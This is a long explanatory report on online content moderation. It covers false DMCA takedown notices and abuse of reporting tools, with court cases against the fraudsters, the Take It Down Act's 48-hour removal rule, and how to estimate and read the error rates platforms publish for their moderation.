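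EFF replies that many creators do not dispute wrongful claims because they are afraid. A dispute can lead to a removal request, which can lead to a strike, and a creator with enough strikes can lose the channel. A creator who depends on YouTube's audience for sponsorship or paid memberships may prefer to give up the advertising revenue on one video. Chris Person runs a channel of video game clips called Highlight Reel, which he had already rebuilt once after losing his job at the website Kotaku. He told EFF he would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again.

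EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, because disputing the claims would take months. Other creators told EFF that YouTube sometimes took far longer than its stated 30 days to release a claim or restore a video, and that they could not reach a person to ask about it.

These accounts come from creators willing to talk to a campaigning organisation, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fear is. But the fear is reasonable given YouTube's rules. A claimant can file a removal request at any point in a dispute, and YouTube warns uploaders that repeated or malicious abuse of the process can bring penalties. YouTube also suggests that anyone unsure whether to dispute a claim get legal advice, which could easily cost more than the video earns.

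Many other people probably leave claims undisputed because they have nothing to gain. Someone who posts a wedding video with a pop song in the background may not mind, or even notice, that a label is earning money from it. Low dispute rates therefore don't show how many unchallenged claims are correct.

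## False takedown notices and abuse of reporting tools

Only a few thousand companies can use Content ID, but anyone can send a takedown notice, a formal demand under US copyright law that a platform remove content. The sender doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright. Anyone can also report a post or an account for breaking a platform's own rules. Platforms rely on both tools because outsiders often know things that software can't detect, such as who took a photo. A dishonest outsider can use the same tools to take down a competitor's products, a critic's posts or a news story.

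### Notice and counter-notice

Under Section 512 of the DMCA, a service that hosts users' material does not have to pay damages for their copyright infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice and meets other conditions, such as closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that complying with a notice is voluntary. A host that ignores one loses the protection and risks a lawsuit.

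A valid notice identifies the copyrighted work and the material to be removed, and includes contact details and a physical or digital signature. The sender must also state that the information in the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised. But they swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, so a real owner who falsely calls a critical review an infringement has not lied under oath.

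The user can reply with a counter-notice, but has to swear to more than the sender of the takedown notice did. The user must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the takedown notice and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless that sender reports having sued.

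Most of the harm from a false takedown notice can come from the wait for the content to be restored. Suppose a host removes a shop's best-selling product page on Monday 7 December 2026, and the owner correctly files a counter-notice the same day. Even if the sender of the original notice takes no further action, the page comes back between 21 and 28 December, after most of the Christmas trade has gone.

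Few users get a counter-notice accepted, which would force the sender of the takedown notice to sue or let the material be restored. Loren (2011) wrote that most online services' practices made counter-notices difficult to use. In the second half of 2022, according to YouTube, uploaders sent counter-notices for just over 4% of the removals requested through its public web form. YouTube accepted fewer than 25% of the counter-notices it received through all its tools. If the rate for the web form was similar, only about one removal in 100 led to an accepted counter-notice. Many of the rejected counter-notices were probably hopeless, since YouTube's examples include an uploader who thought that crediting the owner amounted to permission. Others lacked a required detail, such as the uploader's address.

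A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something is infringing can be liable for the resulting damages and legal costs under section 512(f). In 2004, the federal appeals court that covers California interpreted "knowingly" to mean that an honest belief protects the sender, even if it is unreasonable. Google warns users on its copyright complaint form about a company that had to pay more than $100,000 after targeting material protected by fair use, but Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) argues that the provision is ineffective in practice.

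Courts may be getting tougher on senders of false takedown notices. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) reviewed several recent decisions and noted with surprise that all of them favoured the plaintiff. One involved a man who had pretended to work for the copyright owner, which makes knowing misrepresentation easy to prove. It is much harder to prove against a real owner who says it never thought the use was fair.

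Johnson, a security researcher, criticised the exam-monitoring company Proctorio in a series of tweets that linked to short excerpts of its code, and Proctorio used takedown notices to remove them. He sued, arguing that his posts were fair use and that the company had acted in bad faith. According to EFF, the two sides settled about a year later and Proctorio dropped its copyright claim. The settlement did not decide whether Proctorio had acted in bad faith.

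A user with less money can take a misrepresentation claim to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims forum that can award up to $30,000. But the other side can opt out, and a fraudster has good reason to do so.

### Why removing first is cheap for the host

Hosts rarely argue with a notice because removing the content is cheaper, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a video earns the host 10 cents a year, and leaving it up carries a 1% chance of a $30,000 judgment. The expected cost of leaving it up is $300, and a lawyer's opinion on whether the use is fair would also cost hundreds of dollars. Removing the video costs the host only the 10 cents. Even if the chance of losing in court were one in 100,000, the expected cost of leaving it up would be 30 cents, so removal would still be cheaper. A $30,000 judgment is plausible, since US courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully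 infringed work.

This calculation leaves out the user's losses. A video worth 10 cents to the host may earn its maker most of a month's income through sponsorship. The law also protects the host from the user's claims over a removal made in good faith, as long as the host follows the counter-notice procedure.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They found that the services generally leaned towards removal because they did not want to risk the company over a dispute that mattered little to their business. The chief executive of one music service, which the researchers call SoundLocker, said he had tried to do everything right but did not have $10 million for a lawsuit.

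Hosts don't accept every notice. YouTube rejects copyright requests over a brand name alone, and it sometimes asks claimants to confirm that they considered fair use. But a false notice can still be complete, and a reviewer can check whether a notice is complete much more easily than whether it is true.

### Bulk notices

Large copyright owners often hire specialist companies to find illegal copies. Their software searches for the titles of songs or films, collects links that seem to match and puts them into notices, sometimes hundreds to a notice. The platform's software then checks that each notice is complete and removes the links, possibly without anyone at either company having opened the pages.

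Urban and colleagues describe how automation by notice senders and automation by online services encouraged each other. Bulk forms and special channels for trusted senders made notices to Google very easy to send, so senders sent more of them, and services that received huge numbers stopped having people read most of them. Google's web search received at most a few hundred removal requests a year before 2009 and about 17 million a week by late 2015. Most of the services interviewed still received few notices and had people review them.

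To find out how accurate the notices were, the researchers obtained six months of them (May to October 2013) from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. The set contained 288,675 notices with about 108 million individual requests, almost all sent to Google. The researchers and a team of law students then examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work the sender claimed with the page the sender wanted removed.

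*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* found that 28.4% of the takedown requests it examined were questionable. About 4% targeted pages that plainly did not contain the copyrighted work, such as a notice about a song by the singer Usher that targeted the film *House of Usher*. About 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the copyrighted work or the allegedly infringing material, and about 7% presented a possible fair use defence.

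An estimated 4.5 million requests in the whole set were plain mismatches, meaning they asked for the wrong page to be removed. This figure is projected from a sample, and given the sample's size, the true number could reasonably be anywhere between about 3.5 and 5.5 million.

The 28.4% figure requires more caution. A request that identifies a song badly may still point to an illegal copy, and a possible fair use defence may fail in court. Critics of the study argued that many of the "questionable" notices were less questionable than it claimed. But in 26% of cases the reviewers could not inspect the targeted material, usually because it was already gone, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some that it had refused. Google helped fund the research, though the researchers say it did not influence the methods or results.

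In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, sent mainly by individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were questionable. One woman sent more than half of all the requests in the sample, and hers were all probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share was 36.8%, still higher than in the sample of automated requests. Neither sample contained any counter-notices.

These findings describe notices from 2013, and enforcement companies may have improved their software since. YouTube has newer figures, but they count only the deliberate lies it caught. In 2025, likely false ownership claims made up over 6% of requests sent through its web form and a far smaller share of those sent through its other removal tools. Most of the faults in the 2013 notices looked like carelessness, so professional senders could have a low rate of fraud and still have a high rate of error.

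### Fake notices against T-shirt shops

A seller of printed T-shirts depends heavily on search results, because dozens of shops sell nearly the same shirt. In November 2023, Google sued two men, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, accusing them of using false takedown notices to remove competitors from its search engine. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they had used at least 65 Google accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses, and Google suspected that their notices against another half a million were also fraudulent.

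The men allegedly claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. In some notices they gave their company's name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Google does not say whether it acted on those notices, but it admits that its system removed a significant number of the targeted pages before it or the pages' owners realized what was happening. It also says a notice with all the required elements will probably lead to removal, whether or not it is honest.

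One large retailer suffered most. Between August and December 2022 the men allegedly targeted more than 35,000 of its pages, and its traffic fell sharply over the holiday season. Google estimated that the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million, and that Google itself lost $2 million to $3 million in advertising revenue. The fraud lasted for months even though the retailer spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google's search ads and so presumably had a much better chance of getting Google's attention than a small shop would.

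In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment on 27 September 2024. He permanently barred the defendants from sending false copyright notices to Google and from creating Google accounts. They never answered the suit, so no court tested Google's evidence at trial. Google had asked for no money at that stage, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

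Google believes that both men live in Vietnam, where an American injunction will be hard to enforce. They have already opened 65 accounts under false names and can open more. The injunction does give Google a clear legal basis for acting against them if it recognises them again.

A small company can also win such a case. The California Beach Co. sued Han Xian Du over false notices to Facebook, Instagram and Amazon. The same federal court's *Second Report and Recommendation for Damages, Fees, and Costs* says a judge recommended default judgment in the company's favour. But a company first has to find the sender and pay for a lawyer, and a default judgment against someone who has ignored the case may be worth little.

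### Impersonating Bungie

Bungie, the maker of the video game *Destiny 2*, lets fans post videos based on its games, within limits. In March 2022, many takedown notices were sent to *Destiny 2* channels on YouTube. They seemed to come from CSC Global, Bungie's brand protection company, according to The Game Post's *Bungie Wins Legal Battle Against Destiny 2 YouTuber Over Fake DMCA Takedown*. Some of the notices took down Bungie's own videos.

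Bungie had not sent the takedown notices. It sued before it knew who had sent them, and used a subpoena to obtain data from Google that linked several accounts through their internet addresses. In June 2022 it named Nicholas Minor, a YouTuber known as Lord Nazo.

Bungie had issued a takedown notice against a video that had been on Minor's YouTube channel for eight years. He thought the notice was fake and asked YouTube for help, without success. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTuber Liable For Bogus DMCA Notice “Awareness Campaign” Targeting Bungie*, he then sent 96 false notices to "raise awareness" of the problem.

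Minor's victims were mostly other fans, who had good reason to believe that Bungie had turned against them. The court's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024) says that Minor admitted causing several of them financial and emotional harm. He accepted that he had "gravely messed up" and did not oppose Bungie's motion. On 6 March 2024, Judge Marsha Pechman ruled that he had violated the DMCA, as Bloomberg Law's *Bungie Beats Destiny 2 YouTuber in Fake Copyright Takedowns Case* (2024) reports.

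Bungie originally claimed $7.65 million. The two sides later agreed on damages of $8.1 million, or about $84,000 per notice, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. An individual YouTuber probably can't pay that, but the figure may well deter others. However, it deters only people who expect to be identified, and Bungie needed a lawsuit and a subpoena to identify one amateur.

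### Extortion through copyright strikes

A copyright strike counts towards the loss of a channel, so people can extort money from YouTubers by threatening another one. In early 2019 a stranger filed false copyright claims on videos by two *Minecraft* YouTubers, ObbyRaidz (about 11,000 subscribers) and Kenzo (about 462,000). He offered to withdraw the claims if they paid him, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*.

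Paying the extortionist could look sensible because a counter-notice takes at least two weeks to restore a video and would have given the extortionist the victim's name and home address.

YouTube sued a Nebraska man, Christopher Brady, in August 2019, saying it had traced dozens of false notices under at least 15 identities to him. During his dispute with the YouTuber Cxlvxn, somebody apparently made a false emergency call to send armed police to Cxlvxn's home, which is known as swatting. According to Tubefilter (2019), YouTube alleged in the suit that Brady had misused an address and appeared to have used personal information obtained through the DMCA process, but no court ruled on this.

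The case settled in October 2019. Tubefilter reported that Brady admitted sending dozens of false notices, apologised publicly and agreed to pay $25,000, and that YouTube planned to give the money to a nonprofit that supports creators, not to the people he had tried to extort.

YouTube deserves some credit for bringing the case, since its own losses were small. But ObbyRaidz and Kenzo had to complain on Twitter to get its attention. Some of the false notices came months after users had publicly linked one of Brady's accounts to the scheme, and YouTube could have acted on that link without going to court. It says it now closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

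### Burying news reports

Someone who wants to hide a true and embarrassing news story can rarely win a defamation case, but may be able to make the story look stolen. They copy the article to a new blog, give the copy an earlier date, and send a notice claiming that the newspaper copied the blog. A reviewer who compares the two pages will find identical text and an earlier date on the blog. YouTube calls people who try this "backdaters", and uses "reputation managers" for people who send copyright notices against videos they consider defamatory.

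In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 takedown notices to Google that seemed to be part of an organised campaign of false claims. Complaints have also led platforms to remove videos of police brutality in Ecuador and reporting on fraud investigations in the United States.

When the notice goes to a search engine, the article stays online, but few people will find it. The publisher may not learn of the removal for some time. The DMCA's counter-notice procedure covers material that a service hosts for its users, so the law does not require a search engine to tell a newspaper when it drops one of the paper's pages. Google voluntarily sends some such warnings.

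A search engine could catch many people who backdate blog posts to support false takedown notices, without judging any legal question. Google's record of when it first found each page is fairly good evidence of which came first, unlike the date printed on a post, which proves nothing. If someone claims that a newspaper copied their blog in 2019, but the blog appeared last week, a human should at least review the notice.

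### Coordinated false reports

Reporting an account under a platform's own rules is easier than sending a copyright notice. The person reporting usually picks a category from a menu, signs nothing under penalty of perjury and stays anonymous to the target. US law does not require the platform to act on the report, or to restore anything within 14 days if the removal was wrong.

A group can try to get someone banned by having its members all report the same account. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other government critics this way. Members filed hundreds of complaints about some targets and thousands about others. Some also set up fake accounts in a target's name and reported the real account as the impostor.

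Meta has long told users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something. That is the right rule, but more reports can still make a wrongful removal more likely. Suppose a reviewer wrongly upholds a complaint against an innocent post 5% of the time. If 20 people report the post and each report goes to a different reviewer, the chance that at least one reviewer gets it wrong is about 64%. The platform can avoid this by treating the 20 reports as one case and keeping the first verdict unless someone supplies new evidence.

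Software that judges only the content should give the same result however many times the content is reported. But a system that counts reports as a sign of abuse can be manipulated, because it treats reports from 20 members of one chat group as 20 independent reports. A platform can reduce the problem by giving less weight to reports from people whose past reports were wrong, and to reports that arrive together from connected accounts.

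The target of a ban or takedown often cannot tell what caused it. In 2026 Instagram falsely flagged the account of a touring musician, DJ Qwon, for copyright infringement. He relied on the account for bookings and couldn't get past the automated replies, but he recovered it after the Miami television station WSVN took up his case. The flag could have come from a rival's false notice, a malicious report or an error by Meta's software, and the station did not report which. To keep its safe harbour, a host has to tell the user when it removes something because of a copyright notice, but not when it acts on its own suspicion.

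### The Take It Down Act

Copyright law gives very uneven help to people whose intimate photos are posted without their permission. A woman who took the picture herself probably owns the copyright and can send a takedown notice. If her former partner took it, he probably owns the copyright, and she can't send a notice. If somebody used AI to put her face on another body, she may have no copyright claim at all.

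The Take It Down Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and platforms can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation.

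The short deadline is easy to justify because an intimate image can reach a victim's family and employer within hours, and strangers can save it and post it elsewhere. A law that gave the platform two weeks to consider the request would be nearly useless to the victim.

The same deadline makes false requests more dangerous, because the Act has fewer safeguards than the DMCA:

| | Copyright notice | Report under platform rules | Take It Down request |
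|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender states | Good-faith belief, and authority to act under penalty of perjury | Usually a category from a menu | Good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | None in US law | 48 hours |
| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice, with restoration after 10 to 14 business days | The platform's own appeal, if it has one | None in the Act |
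| Penalty for lying | Damages and legal costs | Usually a penalty on the account | None in the Act |

The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. Because a platform risks a heavy penalty for wrongly refusing a request and almost nothing for wrongly granting one, its incentive to remove is even stronger than under copyright law. An adult performer's rival, or a politician shown in an embarrassing but newsworthy photo, could try to exploit this incentive to get lawful images removed.

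There is a decent argument for leaving out a DMCA-style counter-notice, which would put the image back online unless the victim sued within about two weeks and might force her to deal directly with her abuser. But the law could have required platforms to tell the uploader and review any objection while the image stayed offline, and it could have penalised requests that the sender knew to be false. Neither change would have slowed genuine removals. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported making the abuse a crime but warned that people would misuse the removal system.

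We can't yet tell from the record since May 2026 whether that warning was right. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, refuse or grant by mistake. Nobody has to notify uploaders either, so they may never learn why a picture disappeared. Victims can at least complain to the Commission if a platform ignores their requests.

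## How many decisions are wrong

When violations are rare, a system that wrongly flags only one innocent item in 10,000 can still be wrong about most of the items it flags. Platforms publish some figures that help outsiders judge how often this happens, but the companies do most of the counting themselves, and in different ways.

### Why rare violations lead to many false positives

Suppose users upload 1 billion items, of which 10,000 are violations. If a system catches 90% of the violations (its recall), it correctly flags 9,000 items. The number of innocent items it flags depends on its false positive rate.

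| False positive rate | Violations caught | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | About 100,000 | About 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | About 10,000 | About 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,000 | About 1,000 | About 90% |

In the first row, the system flags about 11 innocent items for every violation. If the company let it close accounts, most of the people who lost them would have done nothing wrong.

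The same software is far more precise when violations are more common. Suppose it screens only items that users have reported, and 1% of those are violations. Out of a million reported items, it would catch 9,000 violations and flag about 100 innocent items, so its precision would be almost 99% with the same false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A company can therefore honestly quote a high precision from tests on suspicious material and get a much lower precision when it runs the software on every upload.

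These numbers are illustrative, and the real base rate for CSAM may well be lower. Microsoft told the European Commission that it identified over 26,000 items of CSAM among the 9.6 billion items it processed worldwide in 2024, or about one in 370,000. The true share must be somewhat higher, since Microsoft can't count what it missed. If its tools had a false positive rate of one in a million, they would also have flagged about 9,600 innocent items, and their precision would have been about 73%.

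### Published error rates for child abuse material

The Commission asked companies that scan private messages in the EU how often their detection of CSAM went wrong. Each company that answered calculated something different.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Items that reviewers rejected, by items that hash matching flagged |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after appeal, by items Meta acted on |
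| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases that led to no action, by all flagged cases |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account penalties reversed, by appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

None of these figures is a false positive rate as defined earlier, because no company divided by the number of innocent items it screened. Google's and Yubo's figures are the most useful, because subtracting each from 100% gives the software's precision before human review.

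Meta's 0.12% error rate includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed. Users appealed about 5% of Meta's 1.5 million actions in 2024, and Meta reversed about 2.3% of the appealed actions. If the other actions were wrong at the same rate, the total would be about 35,000 mistakes instead of 1,800. The real number is probably lower than 35,000, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But 0.12% is surely too low, because it counts every unappealed action as correct. LinkedIn's error rate of zero is even less informative, because it is based on zero reversals out of zero appeals.

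In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers examined 75 files from the EU as potential CSAM and confirmed 31, of which 25 were new material, according to LinkedIn figures in an earlier European Commission report. The sample is tiny, but LinkedIn would have made more wrong accusations than right ones if it had acted on all 75 files without review.

Critics of scanning quote much higher error rates. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against it, puts the rate at 50–75%, citing German police and a former EU commissioner. These figures probably count reports that did not describe a crime under national law, which is a stricter test than whether a company's reviewer agreed with its software. The higher and lower rates could both be roughly right, because a picture can break a company's rules or US law without being a crime under German law.

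The next figures may be delayed. The EU law that allowed this voluntary scanning and required companies to report on it lapsed on 3 April 2026 without a replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

### How certain a platform should be before it acts

A platform rarely knows for sure that an item is a violation, so it has to decide how much certainty is enough. Let p be the probability that the item is a violation, C_wrong the cost of removing an innocent item and C_miss the cost of leaving a violation up. Removing the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when

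p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose the company gives a missed violation a weight of 99 and a wrong removal a weight of 1. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%, so the company should remove an item even when it is 98% likely to be innocent. If the company also counts what the user loses, such as income or an archive of photos, and raises the weight of a wrong removal (C_wrong) to 50, the threshold becomes 50/149, or about 34%.

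If 1,000 items each have a 10% chance of being a violation, removing them all means about 900 wrong removals, and leaving them all up means about 100 missed violations. If each wrong removal counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed violation as 99, removing the items does about 900 units of harm and leaving them up does about 9,900, so removal is better. If counting the user's loss raises the harm of a wrong removal to 50 units, removing the items does about 45,000 units of harm, and leaving them up is better, although the software is equally accurate in both cases.

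The formula also applies to the base-rate table. An item flagged by the system in the first row has about an 8% chance of being a violation, which justifies removal at a threshold of 1% but not at 34%. In the last row, the chance is 90%, which justifies removal at either threshold.

A company that considers only its own costs will tend to set a low threshold, for the same reason that a host removes a video worth 10 cents a year when it receives a copyright notice. C_wrong also depends on the penalty, so pausing someone's uploads and closing their account should have very different thresholds, even when the same classifier triggers both.

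Meta reportedly bans advertisers for fraud only when it is at least 95% certain, as though a wrongful ban were 19 times as harmful as a missed fraudster. That is hard to defend if the harm includes fraud victims' losses, though Meta may take milder steps against advertisers it is less sure about.

The formula assumes that p is a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If only 30% of the items that score 0.8 are violations, a company that sets its threshold at 0.8 will remove some items that are probably allowed. A company can correct for this by checking a sample of items at each score, but it has to repeat the check when the mix of uploads changes.

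For CSAM, C_miss may be enormous, because a missed image can leave a child with an abuser. This is a good reason to send even doubtful images to a trained reviewer quickly. It is a weaker reason to close accounts on a low score, since the review can protect the child without closing the account.

### What appeals can prove

The number of successful appeals can show the minimum number of mistakes a platform has made, but not the total. Many people never appeal, just as YouTube uploaders dispute only about one Content ID claim in 200. Those who do appeal may also have unusually strong cases.

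*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, gives an example. Suppose a platform has said in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes 1 million items, so its error budget is 30,000. It then reverses 47,000 of the removals after appeals, so it has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%. Any mistakes that nobody appealed would raise the total.

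The platform might reply that it granted some appeals it should have refused. If a share ε of the reversals was unjustified, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

The true number is within the budget of 30,000 only if ε is at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or about 36.2%. To claim it met the budget, the platform would have to argue that more than a third of its successful appeals should have failed.

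This argument depends on several assumptions. Every reversal must concern one of the million removals and be counted only once. A company that counts all the reversals it made in March, including those of removals from January, can't divide them by March's removals. The second reviewer must also have had the same evidence as the first and applied the same rules. If a father's appeal succeeds because he sends in a letter from a paediatrician, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available then. For the same reason, the method doesn't work for a company that deliberately gives people who appeal the benefit of the doubt. The 3% must be a commitment for this set of removals, made before the results were known, and not a long-run ambition. "Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own rules, even if those rules are bad.

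Agarwal and colleagues think that when a company seems to have broken its budget, mismatched records are the most likely explanation, and the company should check for them first. This is sensible, but a company that can't match its reversals to its removals also doesn't know exactly which decisions its published accuracy figures describe.

The company can use the bound without waiting for every appeal. In the example, the number of reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived. If the eventual total were 150,000, it would pass 30,000 when 20% had arrived.

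The bound can't show that a platform is doing well. A company can reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals, or by allowing appeals on fewer decisions, without correcting any mistakes. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't reveal a breach of a 3% budget.

Agarwal and colleagues show that an alarm based on comparing reversals with the company's own audit would hardly ever go off. In the audit, staff recheck a random sample of removals. The company could calculate the highest error rate consistent with that sample and use it as the alarm's limit for reversals. If moderation gets worse, an accurate audit finds more errors, so the limit rises too. The alarm goes off only when the audit or one of the assumptions is faulty, so it tests the audit rather than the moderation.

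Confirmed user reports set a similar upper bound on recall, the share of violations that the platform removes. If the platform removes 1 million items but later confirms 140,000 user reports about violations it had left up, its recall can't have been higher than 1,000,000/1,140,000, or about 88%. This bound holds only if the million includes every removal of that kind, whichever team or system made it.

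According to Agarwal and colleagues, the European Commission reported that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms overturned about 30% of them. That is nearly 50 million reversals, though somewhat fewer mistakes if some reversals were unjustified. The total combines many platforms and kinds of decision, so we can't tell from it whether any one company met a target, and the Act doesn't require companies to set one.

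### Accuracy figures in EU reports

The Act requires large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
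| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave an item alone, so it is almost worthless as a measure when violations are rare. YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, which would mean that its software missed nearly every violation. If so, a system that removed nothing would have had practically the same accuracy. The recall is so low that YouTube may not be using the term in its usual sense. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although by its own figures its software missed nearly half of all violations.

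If a platform calculated its precision, recall and error rate from the same items, we can use them to work out how common violations were among those items. For every 100 violations, TikTok's recall implies about 6.2 misses and its precision about 2.3 wrongful removals, or 8.5 errors in total. TikTok also says that 8.2% of its decisions were wrong, so it must have measured only about 104 items for every 100 violations. About 96% of those items were therefore violations, and a system that removed everything would have had a precision of 96%. The same calculation for Facebook gives at least 10,000 items for every 100 violations. TikTok was presumably measuring material it had already singled out as suspicious, while Facebook was measuring something closer to ordinary posts, so it makes little sense to compare the two platforms' figures.

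Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy are inconsistent. A precision of 94% means that 6% of removals are wrongful, and a recall of 95% means that 5% of violations are missed. Together, these errors can't exceed 11% of all items, so accuracy should be at least 89%, but Snapchat reports 84%. The three figures must describe different sets of decisions or use different definitions.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU rules do not define how a company should calculate accuracy. It can recheck a random sample of decisions, which is expensive, or report the share of decisions that users didn't overturn on appeal. With the second method, a company can raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals. Companies have to explain their method, so a careful reader may be able to find out which one they used.

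Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the EU's database of statements of reasons for moderation decisions with the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions, excluding ads, on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database had only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million such actions against 690,000 in the database, and LinkedIn 4 million against 150,000. By contrast, Snapchat reported only 2,961 actions that followed outside notices of illegal content, while the database had nearly 1.8 million.

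X reported to the database that people made almost all its decisions without automation and on the same day that users posted the content. The researchers consider this implausible. X also submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year. The researchers can't tell from the data whether these gaps come from mistakes, different definitions or separate teams within a company. An outsider can't calculate an error rate from the number of reversals without knowing whether a platform made 170,000 decisions or 30 million.

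TikTok's precision of 97.6% in the EU means that about 2.4% of its removals there were wrong. Worldwide, the number of videos it reinstated in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly 5% of the number it removed. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and regions, and some reinstatements may concern earlier removals. TikTok could show whether they do by publishing both figures for the same set of videos.

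### Testing Meta's claims about its mistakes

Meta deserves some credit for publishing an estimate of its precision, the share of all its enforcement actions worldwide that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. People review samples of the content Meta has acted on and label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta then uses the labels to calculate the estimate, with a 95% confidence range.

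Meta produces the figure itself, judging decisions against its own policies. If its moderators and labellers misunderstand a rule in the same way, the figure will not include the resulting errors. Meta says the figure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, so some are unmeasured. The figure is also an average, so a deleted spam comment counts as much as a deleted business advertisement.

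Meta started publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). According to Social Media Today, precision was then more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, a substantial improvement if the measurement is sound. Facebook's share changed little.

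In its EU reports for the second half of 2025, Meta reported precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, much better than its worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2025. The EU figures cover only automated moderation in Europe, so Meta's software may do better there than its enforcement does elsewhere. But the gap is big enough that it would be misleading to quote an error rate for Meta without saying which figures it comes from.

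An average can also hide a short burst of errors. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Automated mistakes often come in batches. In the Discord case, one fault produced thousands of wrongful bans. A human moderator who misreads a rule will affect far fewer people before somebody notices.

Meta has also said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated this, and that its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. If a company removes half as many items and the same share of those removals are wrong, it makes half as many mistakes without becoming more accurate.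 Social Media Today makes the same objection.

This objection doesn't explain the later rise in Instagram's precision, because precision is a share of removals. But Meta could have raised it by leaving doubtful items alone. Meta responds that the share of views going to violating content has stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, so the extra caution has done little harm. That evidence is relevant, but Meta also measures this itself and plans to use AI to help. If the measuring software makes the same mistakes as the moderation software, Meta could fail to notice them.

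Meta's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff and catch 10% more violations, according to company spokesman Daniel Roberts, The Next Web reports. This might mean, for example, that if human moderators removed 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly, the tools would wrongly remove about 78 and correctly remove about 1,001. The share of removals that were correct would then rise from 91% to about 93%, a useful but modest gain.

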